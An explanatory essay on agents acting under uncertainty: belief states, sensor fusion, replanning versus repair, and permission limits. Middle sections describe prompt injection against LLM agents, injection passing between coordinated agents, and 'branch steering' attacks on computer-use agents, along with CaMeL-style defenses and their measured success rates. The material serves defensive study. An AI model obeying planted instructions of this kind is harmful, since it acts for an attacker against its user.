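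The calculation assumes that someone can put numbers on both losses and that the robot has only two choices. In practice, the robot can also look again, which is worthwhile if a second look could change its decision and wouldn't take too much time or effort. The threshold applies only to departures that the robot is allowed to make.

### Ways to get better evidence

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. A laser scanner measures distance, so a shadow that causes a camera error will seldom affect the scanner. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that an error in one sensor affects a vehicle's movement only if it remains after the sensors' readings are combined. If the camera dominates the combined result, the scanner's readings can't correct the camera's errors.

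The agent can also try a quick test action. The robot might roll half a metre to one side, because a shadow on the ground and a solid bar shift differently in the image. A language-model agent that receives an error instead of a booking confirmation can request a list of current bookings from the airline's system before it tries to book again. The result of each action depends on which explanation is correct, and neither action does much harm if the agent has guessed wrong.

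The older a plan is, the more likely it is to be wrong before the agent observes anything. If each open bridge has a 2% chance of closing on any day and then stays closed, a map that was right yesterday gives a 2% chance of closure, as before, while a 30-day-old map gives 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With the older map, one sighting of a closure raises the probability to 94% instead of 28%. Lou and colleagues note that detailed road maps go out of date quickly and are expensive to maintain, so a vehicle that treats all maps as equally fresh will trust some far too much.

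The plan's source matters for a similar reason. An unexpected closure is less likely if the dispatcher's software checked the city's list of closures before choosing the route than if it copied the route from a tourist map.

### Keeping several explanations in mind

The calculations so far cover only two cases, an open bridge and a closed one. A third possibility is that the robot turned too early and is facing the boathouse gate. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this, and that the camera and the scanner each report a barrier at 95% of real gates and at 5% of open bridges.

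| What the robot is facing | Before looking (%) | Camera reports a barrier (%) | Scanner agrees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right bridge, open | 96 | 56 | 6 |
| The right bridge, closed | 2 | 22 | 47 |
| The boathouse gate | 2 | 22 | 47 |

The scanner nearly rules out a shadow, but it can't distinguish the closed bridge from the boathouse, because both have a real gate. More readings of the gate wouldn't help, but a street sign would, even though it provides no information about the gate. If a robot's list of explanations left out the boathouse, the robot would be about 88% sure that the bridge was closed and might report a false closure to the rest of the fleet.

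A set of probabilities like this, which the agent updates as it acts, is called a *belief state*. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proposes keeping it in a program outside the language model. After each action, the program works out how the situation may have changed, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities and chooses the next action. It isn't given the log of earlier actions and observations, because two logs that support the same probabilities can lead a model to different actions if they are worded differently.

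They tested the idea on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses one point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. By the same reasoning as for the detour, opening a door gains points on average only if the agent is more than 100 ÷ 110, or 91%, sure that it is safe. The agent is 85% sure after one reading and 97% sure after two that agree.

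GPT-4o without the engine opened a door after a single reading in all 40 trials and chose correctly in 32. Its results were the same when it kept written notes about what it believed. With the engine, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and chose correctly in 38 trials. Its average score was 3.1 with the engine and −12 without it.

The gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the scores overlap. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration for a different comparison, it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), hardly better than the 80% without the engine. In a simulated security exercise on a six-computer network, the engine made no clear difference to the score, and the version with written notes had the highest average. The abstract reports better scores than six alternatives on both tasks, but the budget covered only two of the six.

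The engine also needs a complete list of possible situations and the error rate of every observation. Tiger's rules include both, but for a website or a city street somebody has to estimate them. If an observation should be impossible in every listed situation, the engine flags it for the operator as a sign that the list is missing something.

### Observations that someone has planted

The 5% false-alarm rate describes accidental causes such as shadows, which appear regardless of where the robot is going. Someone who wants to divert the robot will choose where and when to cause a false alarm, so the 5% rate doesn't apply to deliberate ones.

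Suppose pranksters put up convincing pictures of barriers at a fifth of the open bridges, and the camera mistakes every one for a real barrier. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 24%, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 4, and the chance that a bridge is closed after one sighting is now only 7%. That is below the 10% threshold for the dangerous bridge, so a robot with no way to check further should drive on after a sighting that would previously have justified a detour. The fakes do harm even when the robot's makers know about them, because seeing a real barrier is then weaker evidence that the bridge is closed.

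Lou and colleagues showed how a false observation could make a vehicle's correct route look impossible. They exploited the networks' tendency to draw symmetrical roads by interfering with the cameras from the roadside near forks, which made the networks draw a straight road where there was a turn. In up to 44% of the targeted scenes, the planner could not then find a route to its destination. They also produced the error on a test vehicle in five real places. Further training on asymmetrical roads improved the networks and weakened the attack.

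Such attacks need not look suspicious. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking changes to a road, such as shadows or wet patches, that make a mapping network miss real edges or detect false ones. Standard image-cleaning methods restored at most 36% of the detections lost to these changes, compared with up to 81% of those lost to artificial pixel noise. The search used full access to the network's internals, which few attackers would have. But Wang and colleagues found similar failures in ordinary driving footage, so inspecting the image isn't a reliable way to tell an attack from an accident.

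### Text that works as an instruction

Planted text can give a language-model agent a new task, not just a false belief like the one a fake barrier can give the robot about a bridge. In *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions where the model will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a product review, and the model follows them instead of its user's request. An ordinary ReAct agent is exposed to this at every step because each page it reads enters the same context as the user's request.

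An agent that drops its instructions whenever a page gives a plausible reason will recover well from an outdated guide, but it is also easier to attack, because an attacker only has to supply such a reason. Developers can train models to resist planted instructions or add software that tries to detect them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that these measures help but do not guarantee protection. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe, and they propose limiting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

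### Fixing the plan before reading

One of their six designs, *plan-then-execute*, has the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains, because the schedule comes from the calendar.

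A more flexible design has the model write a short program, which can include branches for different results. A program for the delivery robot might send it to a second bridge if the camera and the scanner both detect a barrier at the first. A convincing fake barrier could then cause a detour, but a prankster couldn't use it to send the parcel to an address of their choice.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this design. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes the program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. When the program needs information from an email or a document, it calls a quarantined model, which can extract the information but cannot use tools.

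Even with fixed steps, an attacker might trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address for an email that the program was going to send. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against security rules before each tool call.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool use with planted instructions. The figure is second-hand, and their citation for it leads to a different paper. They attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose light checks for actions that only read data and strict checks for irreversible actions, which follows the same logic as the detour threshold. They also point out that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, including any attacker's text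 the user pastes in.

### Agents that instruct other agents

The protection also depends on keeping track of which text is trusted. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialised ones, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator's program could copy text planted in a database into its instructions for another agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted text as a trusted request and wrote a program that carried it out. The system was insecure even though every agent had worked as designed.

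Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL so that agents send instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The extended system completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and the extension.

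### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

A fixed plan has to anticipate every situation that matters, which is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. At each stage, the program queries a separate vision model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and takes the matching branch. PLANEX's kernels similarly specified in advance the conditions each step required.

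These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. But planners with the checks succeeded on 58% of 60 tasks within three attempts, while planners without them succeeded on 18%.

Fixing the plan still made the agent much less adaptable. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while watching the screen normally, the version with a fixed plan solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. The 57% counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, so a user would need some way to identify the successful one.

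Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can manipulate an agent whose plan is fixed. In an attack they call *branch steering*, a misleading element on the screen makes the vision model give a false answer, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the answer, but some attacks got past both checks. A fixed plan stops an attacker from inventing new actions, but the agent still has to judge whether its observations are true.

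### A web agent that writes its program first

Adaptability can have smaller drawbacks when the planner has an exact description of what it can do. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a web agent called Baya that writes and tests a program before it contacts the website. They compared it with two ReAct agents. One used only a browser, and the other could also call the same documented functions as Baya, such as a product search. The table gives averages over several models. An attack counts here if it led the agent to take any step towards the attacker's goal.

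| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Attacks with an effect (%) | Seconds per task | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | 60 | 0.16 |
| ReAct, browser and functions | 66.7 | 16.2 | 87 | 0.34 |
| Baya | 77.8 | 0.0 | 327 | 0.70 |

These attacks achieved the attacker's full goal in only one combination of model, agent and website, and in 5.6% of attempts there. The security advantage is real, but it would look smaller in the table if only completed attacks counted.

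Baya's lead in completed tasks also varied. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya led the ReAct agent with the same functions by 22.9 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya led the better ReAct agent by only 2.4 points and did worse on both shopping sites. In the security test on a discussion forum, no attack succeeded against Baya or the ReAct agent with functions when they ran on Claude, but Baya completed 61% of the users' tasks and the ReAct agent completed 92%.

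The method requires a lot of preparation. Chow and colleagues built each site's functions by hand because the sites' own interfaces lacked some operations and left important rules undocumented. Someone would have to repeat this work for every new site and update the functions whenever a site changed.

### Changing a fixed plan safely

Programs written in advance often fail when they first run on the real site. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, calls a fixed one-shot plan brittle and recommends adding a model that reviews the situation and writes a new plan when necessary. But if that model reads untrusted results while replanning, an attacker can use those results to influence it.

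Baya avoids this by limiting the information its planner receives about a failure. The planner gets its old program and an error message from the trusted functions, for example that a request lacked a quantity, and can try again up to three times. It never receives reviews, usernames or any other content from the page. The planner can therefore correct a badly formed request, but it can't respond to information that appears only in the page's text, such as a notice that the shop has moved its returns form.

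Some tasks can't work this way. If a user asks an agent to open an email from the boss and follow its instructions, the actions have to depend on the email. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, the benchmark they used, but they acknowledge that real requests are often less well defined. When a program meets a requirement it has no branch for, they suggest that the agent ask the user for a new request.

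In *Conflux* (2026), each additional source an agent reads can only reduce the set of actions it may take. An agent that reads an untrusted document before a sensitive action may therefore lose permission for that action. It can avoid this by acting first and reading the document afterwards, or by reading it in an isolated branch. But if the document contains an observation that should have changed the action, an agent that acts first learns of the conflict too late.

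## Choosing when to look again and whether to repair, replan or stop

Anything that follows a plan has to choose how long to go without new information, and an agent that acts before it reads a document has, in effect, made that choice. The agent needs to look often enough to avoid continuing with a plan that no longer applies, but not so often that it spends its time checking plans that are still good.

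In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared two extremes: *bold* agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, and *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested both in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones lost time reconsidering plans that were still sound. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they stopped heading for holes that had vanished.

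Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan only when that would change its next action. It usually can't know this without reconsidering, so designers rely on a fixed schedule or on a quick test that shows when to reconsider. PLANEX's kernel check, which showed when Shakey needed a new plan, was one such test.

### How often to check

A short calculation shows what a good schedule depends on. Suppose the delivery robot checks its plan every k steps and each check costs c, which adds c/k to the average cost of a step. Changes that spoil the plan arrive at a rate of λ per step. After such a change, every step until the next check is wasted and costs h. The change can come at any point between two checks, so on average the robot wastes about k/2 steps before it notices. The average cost per step is therefore

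c/k + λhk/2.

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking but increase the cost of wasted steps. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/k² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

k = √(2c/(λh)).

If a check and a wasted step each carry a penalty of 1 and the chance of a change is 0.02 per step, the robot should check every 10 steps, for an average penalty of 0.2 per step. Checking every 5 or every 20 steps raises the average to 0.25, so a moderate error in the schedule does little harm. Checking at every step raises it to about 1.01, five times the minimum.

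Because of the square root, changes must become four times as frequent to halve the interval. The loss from a wasted step affects the interval in the same way. If that loss were 100 instead of 1, the robot should check at every step.

The formula assumes that two changes seldom happen between checks, that a check always reveals the truth, and that losses build up evenly. The last assumption fails for a robot approaching a bridge with a missing section of deck, because the robot loses nothing for many steps and then loses everything in a single step. It should look just before that step, even if no check is scheduled then.

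### Robot arms that move in chunks

Many robot policies use one image to predict a sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*, and carry out some or all of it before using another image. Some execute eight movements per image and others 50 or more. Within a chunk the robot moves open-loop, meaning it doesn't adjust to new observations. Shorter chunks reduce the time spent moving this way, which could make them safer, but researchers who compared chunk lengths have reported conflicting results.

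*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) explains why keeping to one approach conflicts with reacting to new observations. A human demonstrator's next action depends partly on things the current image doesn't show, such as how long they have already paused or which side they chose to approach from. Policies usually receive little or no history, because extra history can make them worse when demonstrations are limited, as it did for the networks that learned to repeat the previous action. A policy that chooses anew from every image can therefore start towards the left of an object, switch to the right, then switch back. A policy that carries out a chunk of actions before looking again keeps to one approach within that chunk, but it can't respond to anything that happens in the meantime.

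They tested this in a simulation where a demonstrator walks along a line of positions and pauses in the middle. When every forward move worked, a policy with ten-step chunks reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of forward moves failed at random, five-step chunks did best, and when 40% failed, looking after every step did best. As in the formula, less predictable conditions call for shorter intervals. But looking again has a drawback here, because each new prediction may lead the policy to abandon a good approach halfway. The formula leaves this out unless c includes it.

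Their remedy, Bidirectional Decoding, makes a fresh prediction at every step. The policy produces a batch of possible chunks, 16 by default, and a program selects one using two criteria. The first favours chunks close to the remainder of the chunk chosen one step earlier, which keeps the approach consistent. The second favours chunks that resemble the output of the fully trained policy and differ from that of an early, poorly trained version. Liu and colleagues point out that consistency alone could preserve a bad choice, for instance when the object has moved since the last prediction.

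The table gives success rates on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The researchers added random noise to the robot's movements.

| Method | No noise (%) | Noise level 1.0 (%) | Noise level 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, several movements per look | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary sampling, one movement per look | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
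| Bidirectional Decoding, several movements per look | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Bidirectional Decoding, one movement per look | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

With noise, using Bidirectional Decoding at every step worked best. Without noise, it recovered only about a third of the performance the ordinary policy lost by looking again at every step. Across seven simulated tasks, it improved success by 32% in relative terms over an ordinary policy that also looked again at every step, so the figure doesn't show an advantage over executing longer chunks.

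The method was more useful when a real robot arm had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along by a string. It succeeded about twice as often as the alternatives, though each method had only 20 attempts. On Push-T, the method roughly doubled the computing time per prediction, from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

### Moving while the next chunk is computed

The world can change while a large policy computes its next chunk of actions. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines *inference delay* as the time between taking an observation and having the resulting actions ready. During this delay, a robot must either stop and wait or keep moving with actions from the old chunk, which are based on an older image.

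*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) presents *real-time chunking*, which makes the second option smoother. The method computes the next chunk in the background and estimates the delay from recent delays. The new chunk has to continue from the old actions that the robot is already committed to carrying out during the delay. The rest of the old chunk also guides the new one where they overlap. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a variant that trains the policy to continue from the committed actions alone, so the rest of the old chunk no longer directly influences the new one.

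In both versions, an image cannot affect the robot's movements until the computation that uses it finishes. Suppose a robot carries out 50 commands per second, starts a new computation every 25 commands, and carries out 5 commands while each computation runs. If a person steps in front of it just after it takes an image, its movement may not change for 30 commands, or 0.6 seconds.

The movement looks smooth throughout, which can make the robot seem more alert than it is. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as requiring only that the robot always has a next action available. This is separate from how quickly the robot reacts, and it doesn't guarantee success. A robot that works near people therefore also needs something faster, such as a bumper switch that cuts power to the motors without waiting for the policy.

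### Long plans that rest on guesses

A language-model agent makes a similar choice when it decides how many actions to plan in one call to the model. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that plan only as far as observed facts allow with agents that guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal.

In the main test, an agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect. Some of the guessing agents also received statistics about the layouts, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of the buildings. Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each attempted 100 problems and solved nearly all of them when they wrote the plans directly. The table averages their results. A failed attempt is usually a plan that ends in a rejected action, such as walking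 into a wall.

| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from observed facts | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Guesses and plans to the goal | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| The same, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| With statistics, becoming conservative after failures | 1.05 | 2.87 |

With the statistics, planning to the goal took about 42% fewer model calls than planning from observed facts, but it led to 1.5 more failed attempts per problem. It is the better method only if avoiding a failed attempt is worth less than about 1.2 model calls. Without the statistics, that threshold falls to about 0.2 calls, so planning to the goal is hardly ever worthwhile.

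The only consequence of a rejected move in this simulator is an error message. Huang and colleagues suggest planning further ahead on websites where the agent can undo a wrong click, and less far ahead when automating laboratory work, where an error may be irreversible. They haven't tested either recommendation in practice.

The 42% is also too high an estimate of the benefit of commitment itself, because the agents that planned from observed facts never received the statistics. If they had, they could have used them just to decide which room to explore first, and might have saved calls without relying on an unseen door. Huang and colleagues left that combination for later work.

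In simulated households, the agents relied on common sense about where objects belong. DeepSeek-Flash needed 3.8 calls when it guessed and 5.7 when it didn't. Gemini-3-Flash, tested on only ten problems, needed slightly more calls when it guessed than when it didn't.

The experiment doesn't show how much harm false statistics would do, because Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same 100 problems they used for testing, so the percentages were always accurate. But they found signs that the models relied too much on the statistics when writing a formal description of the building for a separate planning program. The models tended to enter likely connections as facts, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes did so even after observing that the connection was absent. When Gemini-3-Flash had the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem.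 The other two models showed no such rise.

### Interrupting a learned routine

Some agents learn routines, such as "follow the canal path to the bridge", and normally finish one before choosing another. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave a rule for when such an agent should abandon a routine before finishing it.

Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the agent can expect if, in situation s, it continues routine o and then chooses routines in its usual way. Let V(s) be the reward it can expect if it drops the routine and makes its usual choice now. It should interrupt the routine whenever

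Q(s, o) < V(s).

For example, if the canal path is crowded and the robot estimates 14 more minutes that way but 9 by road, it should take the road.

If the values are correct, an agent that always applies the rule does at least as well on average as one that always finishes its routines. If the agent interrupts only once, when the inequality holds, and then behaves as before, its expected return from that moment is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), and nothing earlier has changed. Allowing another interruption later improves what follows in the same way.

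The condition that the values be correct is hard to meet. If a robot learned its values on errands where the bridge was nearly always open, it may still estimate a high reward for continuing when it finds the bridge closed, so the rule won't make it stop. The situation s must also include everything relevant to future rewards, which is hard to ensure when the agent sees only part of the world.

Random errors in the values cause needless switching. Suppose the current routine and five alternatives are all equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error of the same typical size. The current routine will have the highest estimate only one time in six, so the agent will switch the other five times and gain nothing. If the errors change from step to step, it may keep switching without finishing anything. Requiring an alternative to be better by some margin, as a hysteresis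 guard does, reduces needless switching. A margin is also reasonable when switching itself causes some loss, since the proof assumes the values already include any such loss.

### A threshold for repair and replanning

Once an agent knows that its plan is broken, it has to decide how much of the plan to change. *Repair* changes only the damaged part, while *replanning* makes a new plan from the current state. The agent can also abandon the goal or hand the problem to a person. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, proposes a mathematical model for this choice in a preprint. The preprint's numerical checks test the mathematics, not deployed agents.

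The model compares three payoffs:

- Repair is worth V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σnδ_R(d).
- Replanning is worth V − c_P − σnδ_P.
- Abandoning the plan is worth W.

V is the value of the best plan still available, n is the number of remaining steps, and d is the share of those steps affected by the damage. Δ(d) is how much worse a repaired plan may be than a fresh one. Producing the new plan costs c_R(d) for repair and c_P for replanning. Repair changes the plan by δ_R(d) per step, and replanning changes it by δ_P. The *stability price*, σ, is the cost of each unit of change to people or other agents who relied on the old plan.

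Repair loses value as the damage, d, spreads, while the value of replanning stays the same. If replanning is worth more than abandoning, the agent should therefore repair when d is below some threshold d* and replan when d is above it. However, if the stability penalty is high enough, repair is better than replanning however far the damage spreads.

### How far the damage spreads

A failed step can spoil later steps that depend on it. If an airline cancels a flight, the traveller may also miss a train connection and a museum booking that evening. Tewari counts the broken step and every later step that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

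If each step in a plan of n steps is equally likely to break, the expected number of affected steps is 1 + R/n, where R is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other. In a fully serial plan of 12 steps, each step depends on all the earlier ones, so there are 66 such pairs and the expected number is 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 steps, or 54% of the plan. If the same 12 steps form three independent chains of four, there are 18 pairs and the expected number is 2.5 steps, or 21%.

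These figures are upper limits when a step has a good substitute. If another flight arrives at the same time as the cancelled one, the train and the museum need no change.

### A worked example with 12 steps

Suppose an agent has 12 steps left and replanning has a penalty of 6. Repair has a penalty of 8d and also makes the plan worse by 10d. Replanning changes 0.7 units per step and repair 0.5d. The stability weight is 0.5.

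The total burden is 6 + 0.5 × 12 × 0.7 = 10.2 for replanning and 8d + 10d + 0.5 × 12 × 0.5d = 21d for repair, where d is the depth. The two are equal when d is 10.2/21, or about 0.49. Repair has the lower burden below that depth, and replanning has the lower burden above it. If the agent knows only that one step has broken, it should replan a serial plan, where the expected depth is 0.54, and repair three parallel chains, where the expected depth is 0.21.

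If the agent can find out which step broke, it should use the actual damage instead of the average. In the serial plan, a break at step 8 affects five steps, or 42% of the plan, so repair is better for a break at that step or later, and replanning is better for a break in the first seven. Choosing by position lowers the average burden from 10.2 to about 8.1, so locating the fault is worthwhile if it adds no more than about 2 units. In the three chains, a single break affects at most four steps, so repair is always better. Locating the fault doesn't change that decision, though the agent may still need to find the fault to fix it.

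The best choice can change again if the agent can abandon the plan. Suppose the best available plan is worth 20, so replanning yields 9.8, while handing the task to a colleague yields 12. The agent should then never replan. It should repair the plan if less than 38% of it is affected and otherwise hand over the task.

All these calculations assume that the plan is broken. An agent that is unsure whether a step has failed as reported must also account for that uncertainty.

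### The price of changing a plan

These results depend heavily on the stability price. In the example, setting it to zero lowers the repair threshold from 0.49 to 0.33, because only the direct costs then matter. At any price above 5, the agent prefers repair to replanning even when the damage reaches every step.

Tewari argues that the stability price will matter more as language models make planning easier. If replanning in the example took almost no effort, the threshold would be 0.2 at a stability price of 0.5. With no stability price, the threshold would fall to zero and the agent would make a new plan after every disturbance, however small. Someone who had approved the earlier plan would then have to review each new one. Tewari therefore recommends penalizing the agent for how much it changes the plan.

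It is hard to say how large the penalty for changing a plan should be. Designers can log how much computation an agent uses and measure how much two plans differ, but they have to estimate how much a change disrupts everyone else. If they set the penalty too high, the agent will stick to plans it should change.

A fixed penalty for every revision has a different effect. For example, a supervisor may have to approve any new version of the plan, however little has changed. This adds the same penalty to repair and replanning, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But the agent can avoid the penalty by continuing with the old plan, so it will do that more often.

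When changing a plan would take a lot of resources, an agent can be right to keep one that it would not choose if it were starting again. If the old plan in the example still worked but wasted 1 unit on each of five remaining steps, keeping it would waste 5 units and replacing it would take 10.2, so the agent should keep it. In this pattern, called *hysteresis*, the agent tolerates a growing mismatch up to some limit before it revises the plan. Two agents in the same situation may therefore follow different plans because they started with different ones.

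In the version of the model with repeated disruptions, each repair adds a small penalty for keeping the plan, and these penalties accumulate. If the total can grow large enough, the agent should eventually discard the plan and build a new one. Tewari notes that this result assumes repairs always add to the penalty, although a good repair can also simplify a plan.

### Evidence from earlier planning programs

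Tewari compares the model with two sets of published experiments. In 2006, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina compared repair with replanning, using automated planning programs that predate language models. According to Tewari, in one set of delivery problems repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66%. Repair's advantage also grew with the size of the problem. The model gives the same result if the effort of replanning grows with the size of the whole plan and that of repair grows only with the size of the damaged part.

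This supports the assumption that repair changes less, but it doesn't test whether agents do better when they switch methods at the calculated threshold. Tewari cites a proof from the 1990s that repairing an existing plan is, in the worst case, no easier to compute than planning from scratch.

### Revising a disrupted trip

The other comparison uses a benchmark of travel plans. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three programs an accepted itinerary in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable.

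The replanning program, LLM-Z3, used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. IPyHOPPER, the repair program, used no language model. It divided the old itinerary into tasks and subtasks, replaced the part that failed, and tried replacing a larger part if that didn't work. The third program, an adapted version of iTIMO, used a language model to add, replace or delete items in the itinerary. The table shows the results for LLM-Z3 and iTIMO with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The single disruptions include some trips for which no valid itinerary existed, and the correct answer was to say so.

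| Measure | Replanning (LLM-Z3) | Repair (IPyHOPPER) | Direct editing (iTIMO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption (%) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| Success, two or three disruptions (%) | 93.0 | 89.0 | 67.0 |
| Changes to the itinerary, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes to the itinerary, two or three disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tokens per case, one disruption | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
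| Tokens per case, two or three disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

Among the itineraries that each program revised successfully, repair kept about 93% of the original after one disruption, and replanning kept about 65%. A traveller who had already paid for hotels or arranged to meet friends would have good reason to prefer repair, even though the two methods succeeded equally often.

Replanning does not have to change so much of an itinerary. LLM-Z3 had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary and used it only to measure the differences afterwards. A replanning program that also tried to keep existing bookings might preserve many more of them. The large difference in the table therefore reflects these particular programs as well as the two general methods.

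The results with several disruptions only weakly support Tewari's inference that replanning becomes better when damage is deep. Of the 200 cases, both programs solved 167, only replanning solved another 19, and only repair solved another 11. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. With the other two language models tested, replanning did worse than IPyHOPPER. Also, 12 of the repair program's 22 failures were timeouts after 300 seconds, so a longer limit might have changed which program solved more cases.

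The cases also used different itineraries for different combinations of disruptions, so Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that the number of disruptions caused the differences. Their benchmark did not measure how far damage spread through the dependencies in each plan, which a proper test of the threshold would need. Tewari placed these results on the model's diagram of repair and replanning only by rough judgement, without fitting the model to the data.

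The token counts are a more serious problem for the model, in which repairing slight damage takes little work. Direct editing used 17 times as many tokens as replanning to make about one change. Many of those tokens probably went on reading the itinerary and the available alternatives, which an editing program has to do however small the change. If repair had a fixed overhead of 5 in the 12-step example, the threshold would fall from 0.49 to 0.25. If the overhead exceeded 10.2, the agent should never repair.

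IPyHOPPER fits the assumption better for most trips. Its median time was about two seconds with either one or several disruptions, but its average rose from 2 seconds with one to 20 with several because some cases ran to the time limit. An agent can't always predict from the amount of damage how long a repair will take, so it needs a time limit for the attempt and a fallback for when time runs out.

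### Recognising that no valid plan exists

Sometimes neither repair nor replanning can work. In 125 of the 500 single-disruption cases, the traveller required a particular hotel that was no longer available. A program could produce an itinerary with another hotel, but that itinerary would violate the request. Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the program recognised the conflict.

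With Gemini, LLM-Z3 refused correctly in all 125 cases. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and the same solver, it did so in only 68%. The most likely reason is that the language model didn't pass the hotel to the solver as a firm requirement, so the solver had an easier problem. Direct editing refused correctly every time with Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 48% of the time with Qwen 3.8 Flash.

Including the impossible trips changed which program scored higher. With DeepSeek, replanning saved 338 of the 375 trips that could be saved, while direct editing saved 318. But replanning failed to recognise 40 impossible trips, so its overall success rate was 84.6%, compared with 88.6% for direct editing.

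An agent that runs out of time or ideas has not shown that a trip is impossible. Yuan and colleagues counted timeouts and invalid itineraries as failures, even in cases with no solution. After trying 25 combinations of flights and hotels without success, an agent can accurately report that it found nothing. It can report that no solution exists only if it has ruled out every other combination or found a requirement that nothing can satisfy. The traveller might extend the search after the first report, but would have to give up the hotel after the second.

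## When an agent may set the plan aside and when it must ask

A program can find another hotel in seconds, but only the traveller can decide whether to accept it. The delivery robot at the closed footbridge also has some decisions it can make itself and others it can't. It may take a different street without asking, because the dispatcher's software chose the footbridge only as a way to reach the customer. It may not cut through a private yard, even if that is the quickest remaining route.

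A *step* is something an agent does because the plan's author expected it to help reach the goal. A *limit*, such as a spending cap, a ban on entering certain places or a requirement to get approval, restricts how the agent may reach the goal, whichever steps it takes. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether ignoring the instruction would still matter if the agent reached the goal. Nobody will mind that a delivery robot skipped the planned footbridge if the parcel arrives on time by another street. But if the robot cuts through an off-limits yard, the yard's owner has a complaint even when the parcel is on time.

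Suppose A is the set of actions the agent has permission to take, and o is everything it has observed. The agent should

choose the action a in A with the highest expected value, given o.

A new observation changes the expected values, so it can justify replacing one step with another, but it doesn't add anything to A, the set of permitted actions. For example, the threshold for taking a detour is used only to compare actions already in A. The exception is a conditional limit, such as "stay out of the yard unless the gate is open", where an observation can establish that the limit does not apply.

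A designer could instead set a large penalty for breaking each limit, say 100 units for entering the yard. The robot would then enter whenever it estimated the benefit at more than 100 units. One bad estimate could send it into the yard, and so could a prankster's notice that exaggerated the danger of every other route.

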